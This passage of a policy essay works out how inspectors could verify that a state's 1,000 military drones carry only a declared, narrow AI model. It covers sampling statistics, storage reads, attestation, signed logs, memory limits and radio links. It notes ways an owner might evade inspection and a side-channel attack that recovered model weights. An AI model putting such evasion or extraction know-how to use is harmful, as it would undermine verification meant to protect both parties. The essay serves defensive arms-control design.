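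He proposed detecting changes after a visit by keeping a hash of the approved code, or by fixing a sensor to the drone to pick up the faint electromagnetic signals its computer emits. The sensor would learn the drone's normal pattern and alert inspectors to an unfamiliar one. In research he cited, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers can change the signal. Even one false alarm per drone per year would mean almost three a day across the fleet.

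Later work casts doubt on Mittelsteadt's view that the signals revealed too little to endanger the owner's secrets. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called BarraCUDA that recovered a model's weights from the emissions of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer. The attackers needed about 15 million recordings over ten days. They also had to know the model's design, hold the device and choose its inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights by a related method, measuring power use, is harder than people think. Still, a sensor that stayed on a drone for years could record for far more than ten days, and an air force would have good reason to refuse it. The inspection described below uses no such sensor.

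### What the owner declares

The owner lists the serial number of every drone and describes its computer, radios and software. Suppose each computer has 1 gigabyte of working memory and 16 gigabytes of storage. The declared model has 50 million weights and takes up 100 megabytes. The owner gives a reference copy of the model to a joint laboratory, where both sides test whether its abilities are as narrow as the owner claims.

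The software list could follow a format that civilian companies already use. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) recommends a "software bill of materials", an inventory of a drone's software components and the other components they depend on. The list would help inspectors notice an undeclared program, but a rival could also use it to work out which known flaws to try. To limit this risk, the owner could hand over only a hash of each component and identify the component if a dispute arose.

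The declaration has to cover the whole drive, not just the model file. The approved software could include enough random numbers to fill all but 200 megabytes of the unused space, which would be left for maps and flight logs. A 1.5-gigabyte general model would then fit only if the owner removed something inspectors expected to find.

Inspectors also need to know that a drone they see is one of the declared 1,000. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, proposed giving the owner exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons. A single untagged weapon would then be evidence of a violation, so nobody would have to count the whole force at once. They warned against tagging a part that the owner could easily move, such as a tank's fender, because the owner could bolt the same part onto one tank after another. A drone's tag should therefore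 go on its computer board rather than its wing.

### Choosing drones and reading their storage

When the inspectors give notice, the owner must stop all software updates. Both sides then contribute to a random draw of serial numbers, and the owner has a few hours to present those drones.

The owner will probably report some drones as broken or away on a mission. If it can excuse 20 drones this way, it can hide the 20 it has altered. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that the inspected side might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. Excused drones should therefore stay on the list until inspectors have seen them or their wreckage.

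Reading the storage with simple tools is possible but unreliable. In *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones*, More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho (2026) clipped an inexpensive reader onto the memory chips of three types of hobby drone. On two of them, every successful reading gave the same hash, but readings succeeded only about half the time with one kind of clip and 75% of the time with another. Each reading of the third drone produced a full-length copy, but the copies had different hashes, so a device that showed only "yes" or "no" would have wrongly reported an alteration.

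Inspectors should therefore read each drone at least twice and record a result only if the readings agree. At 100 megabytes a second, reading 16 gigabytes takes 160 seconds, so two readings of each of 138 drones would take about 12 hours:

138 × 2 × 160 seconds = 44,160 seconds

The software on military drones would probably be harder to read. The chips in the hobby drones held no more than 16 megabytes and had little protection, while a military drone's drive is likely to be much larger and encrypted. The owner would have to supply the key or build a way for inspectors to read the encrypted data and compare it with an agreed version.

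Having the drones report on their own software would be quicker. Engineers have designed attestation schemes that check a whole swarm at once, and *ESAU* (2026) defines the result as a single bit, 1 if the attestation succeeds and 0 if it fails. The definition assumes an attacker who can alter the software on any drone and change the messages it sends. But the scheme relies on the owner to say which devices belong to the swarm. Under an arms-control agreement, the owner is the suspect and may also have made the drones' security chips.

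*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that even honest attestation certifies only the installed software, not what the device later computes. A newer technique, proof of execution, adds signed evidence that a particular program processed a given input and produced a given output. Inspectors could use it to test the declared model inside a drone, though it would not rule out that other programs also ran.

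The inspectors also open the casing and compare the processor, memory chips and radios with the declaration. Chip labels can be false, so they run a program that fills and reads back all the declared memory, and take away a few randomly chosen boards to examine more closely. Finally, they seal the casing.

### How many drones to inspect

Suppose the owner has altered 20 of the 1,000 drones. If inspectors check 138 at random, 862 remain unchecked. The violation escapes only if all 20 altered drones are among those 862:

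862/1000 × 861/999 × … × 843/981 = 0.05

The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered drone. Los Alamos uses the same mathematics to check its stocks of nuclear material. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, gives the general formula for *N* items, of which *d* are defective and inspectors check *n*:

chance of picking none = (*N* − *d*)! × (*N* − *n*)! ÷ [*N*! × (*N* − *d* − *n*)!]

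An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number. The table's first three rows come from his figures for a stock of 1,000 items, and the last two apply his formula to smaller violations.

| Altered drones out of 1,000 | Drones to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 30 | 94 |
| 20 | 138 |
| 10 | 258 |

The number of drones inspectors need to check depends less on the size of the fleet than on the share of it that the owner has altered. If 3% of the drones were altered, inspectors would need to check 94 in a fleet of 1,000 and only 98 in a fleet of 10,000.

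Selecting an altered drone helps only if the inspectors recognise the alteration. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) combines the chance of selecting a defective item with the chance of identifying it. If each check has only a 50% chance of recognising an altered drone, inspecting 138 drones gives a 76% chance of detecting the violation instead of 95%. The inspectors would have to check 278 to get back to 95%.

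Checking more drones helps only if the errors are random, as they might be with a loose clip. A deliberate deception is more likely to work on every drone or on none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner has found a way to fool the reader completely. The chance of detection is then:

0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5%

Inspecting all 1,000 drones would raise it only to 50%. In that case, a second way of reading the storage would be a better use of the money than a larger sample.

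The sample must also come from the whole fleet. If the drones were spread equally over ten bases and inspectors visited two, an owner who kept all 20 altered drones at one base would have an 80% chance of avoiding detection, however carefully the inspectors worked. The owner could bring the selected drones to one place, which would keep inspectors away from the bases but give the owner more time to change the software.

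A 95% chance of detection is demanding by nuclear standards. Bevill and colleagues used invented but realistic figures for an enrichment plant and calculated an 11.2% chance of detecting a theft, assuming the violator divided it in the way least likely to be noticed. Nuclear inspectors can tolerate some low figures because they visit repeatedly and have other evidence.

### Copies, updates and radio links

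Even a perfect check of all 1,000 drones would miss copies of a forbidden model stored elsewhere, perhaps on a technician's laptop at the same base. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that log every transfer of a model's weights, so that an owner could prove which devices had received them. This might help with a secret model trained and kept on such chips, but not with a published one.

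Tags would make it harder to keep a second fleet to run a forbidden model, much as START's serial numbers made it hard to service a hidden missile at a declared base. By Fetter and Garwin's reasoning, the owner would need separate places to store and repair the extra drones, and more people would know about them. Inspectors at the drone factories could also make a second fleet harder to build. Scher and Thiergart estimated that monitoring military production might be feasible within two to four years, but they expected privacy concerns and a lack of political will to be large barriers.

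A software update after the visit is a more immediate danger. Each drone could keep a log in which every entry contains the hash of the one before, so that deleting or changing an old entry would break the chain. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) explains that an ordinary log is not enough because the organisation that writes it also controls the system that could alter it. The paper proposes that a security chip sign each record with a key that never leaves the chip. An outside auditor would check the signature, the system software and the hash of the model. The audit relies on the chip manufacturer's certificate, so an inspector would still have to trust a company that might be in the drone owner's country.

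Inspectors who returned every three months could use the log to detect a change made the day after their last visit, but they would find it only at the next visit, and by then the owner might have used the altered drones in a war. Mittelsteadt suggested that a device could periodically broadcast a fresh hash, which would give earlier warning. But Fetter and Garwin insisted that a tag must not help a rival locate weapons in real time, and a regular radio signal might do that. The owner could instead collect the hashes at its bases and forward them a day late, without saying where each drone was.

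The limit on memory is more useful because software can't change it. A base could copy a 1.5-gigabyte model onto a drone in two minutes over a connection of 100 megabits a second, but the model would not fit in 1 gigabyte of working memory. To run it at a useful speed, technicians would have to replace the memory in every drone. At two hours a drone, 20 technicians would need 100 working hours, or about two and a half weeks. An inspection could catch them in that time, and they would have to break the seals. The limit would not exclude every general model. One with 500 million weights at 4 bits each needs only 250 megabytes, but it would be much less capable.

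Chips that run only approved models, as Scher proposes, would be a more ambitious safeguard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting such devices to military systems, but calls the idea "still quite speculative" and leaves open whether arms-control commitments can be translated into rules that a chip could check. The owner would also have to rely in wartime on drones restricted by a device that its rival had helped to design.

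The radio link remains a gap even if nobody changes the drone, because a general model at a distant control station could receive the camera pictures and send back instructions. A 100-kilobyte photograph takes less than a second to send at 1 megabit a second, and a new course takes only a few bytes. Limiting the link to 10 kilobits a second would increase the sending time to 80 seconds per photograph. It would also stop a human operator from watching live video, which could make the drones more dependent on their own AI.

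Mittelsteadt's zones offer a clearer approach. If inspectors can't see inside a control station, they should count it as a quarantine zone and assume its commands could come from AI. The two states could then either open the stations to inspection or accept that their agreement covers only the models on board.

### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Cost in secrecy | Cost in readiness |
|---|---|---|
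| Declaring hardware and software | A rival may learn which known flaws to exploit | Urgent software repairs wait for a new approved version |
| Reading selected drones | Mission data could leak through a badly designed reader | 138 drones are out of service during the visit |
| Opening the casing | Inspectors see the circuit board and radios | Some boards may suffer damage |
| Tags and seals | Records may reveal which drones need frequent repair | Repairs away from base break seals |
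| Update logs | A burst of updates may reveal preparations for an operation | A faulty log can ground a drone or cause a dispute |
| Limited memory | Very little | The drone is less capable and harder to upgrade |
| Inspecting control stations | Inspectors may learn how crews direct an attack | Stations stop work during the visit |

The average loss of flying time would be small. If each of four yearly inspections took 138 drones out of service for a day, the owner would lose 552 of its 365,000 drone-days a year, or about 0.15%. But almost 14% of the fleet would be unavailable on each inspection day, and an owner might fear that its rival had timed the visit to precede an attack. Drawing about 20 new serial numbers a day for a week would keep more drones available, but the owner could not update any drone until the week was over.

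Slow approval of updates could be a worse problem. If the joint laboratory took ten days to approve the repair of a serious flaw, the whole fleet would be vulnerable during that time, and the inspectors' government might know about the flaw. The agreement could allow emergency updates as long as the owner logged them and submitted the new software afterwards. An owner could cheat by declaring false emergencies, so the agreement would have to limit how often it could declare one.

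### What the inspectors could conclude

If all 138 drones pass, the inspectors can report that these devices matched the declaration on that date, as far as their equipment could tell. They can also draw a weaker conclusion about the other 862. If the owner had altered 20 or more of the 1,000 drones in a way the check would detect, the inspectors would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. The probability that the owner is honest also depends on what else the inspectors know about the owner, so it need not be 95%.

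If one drone fails the inspection, the inspectors should repeat the reading with different equipment and compare the drone's log with those of neighbouring drones. A worn contact or an interrupted update could explain a single mismatch, but the same undeclared file on several drones would be much harder to explain. The inspectors should record a drone as unverified, not as passed, if the owner takes it away before they finish.
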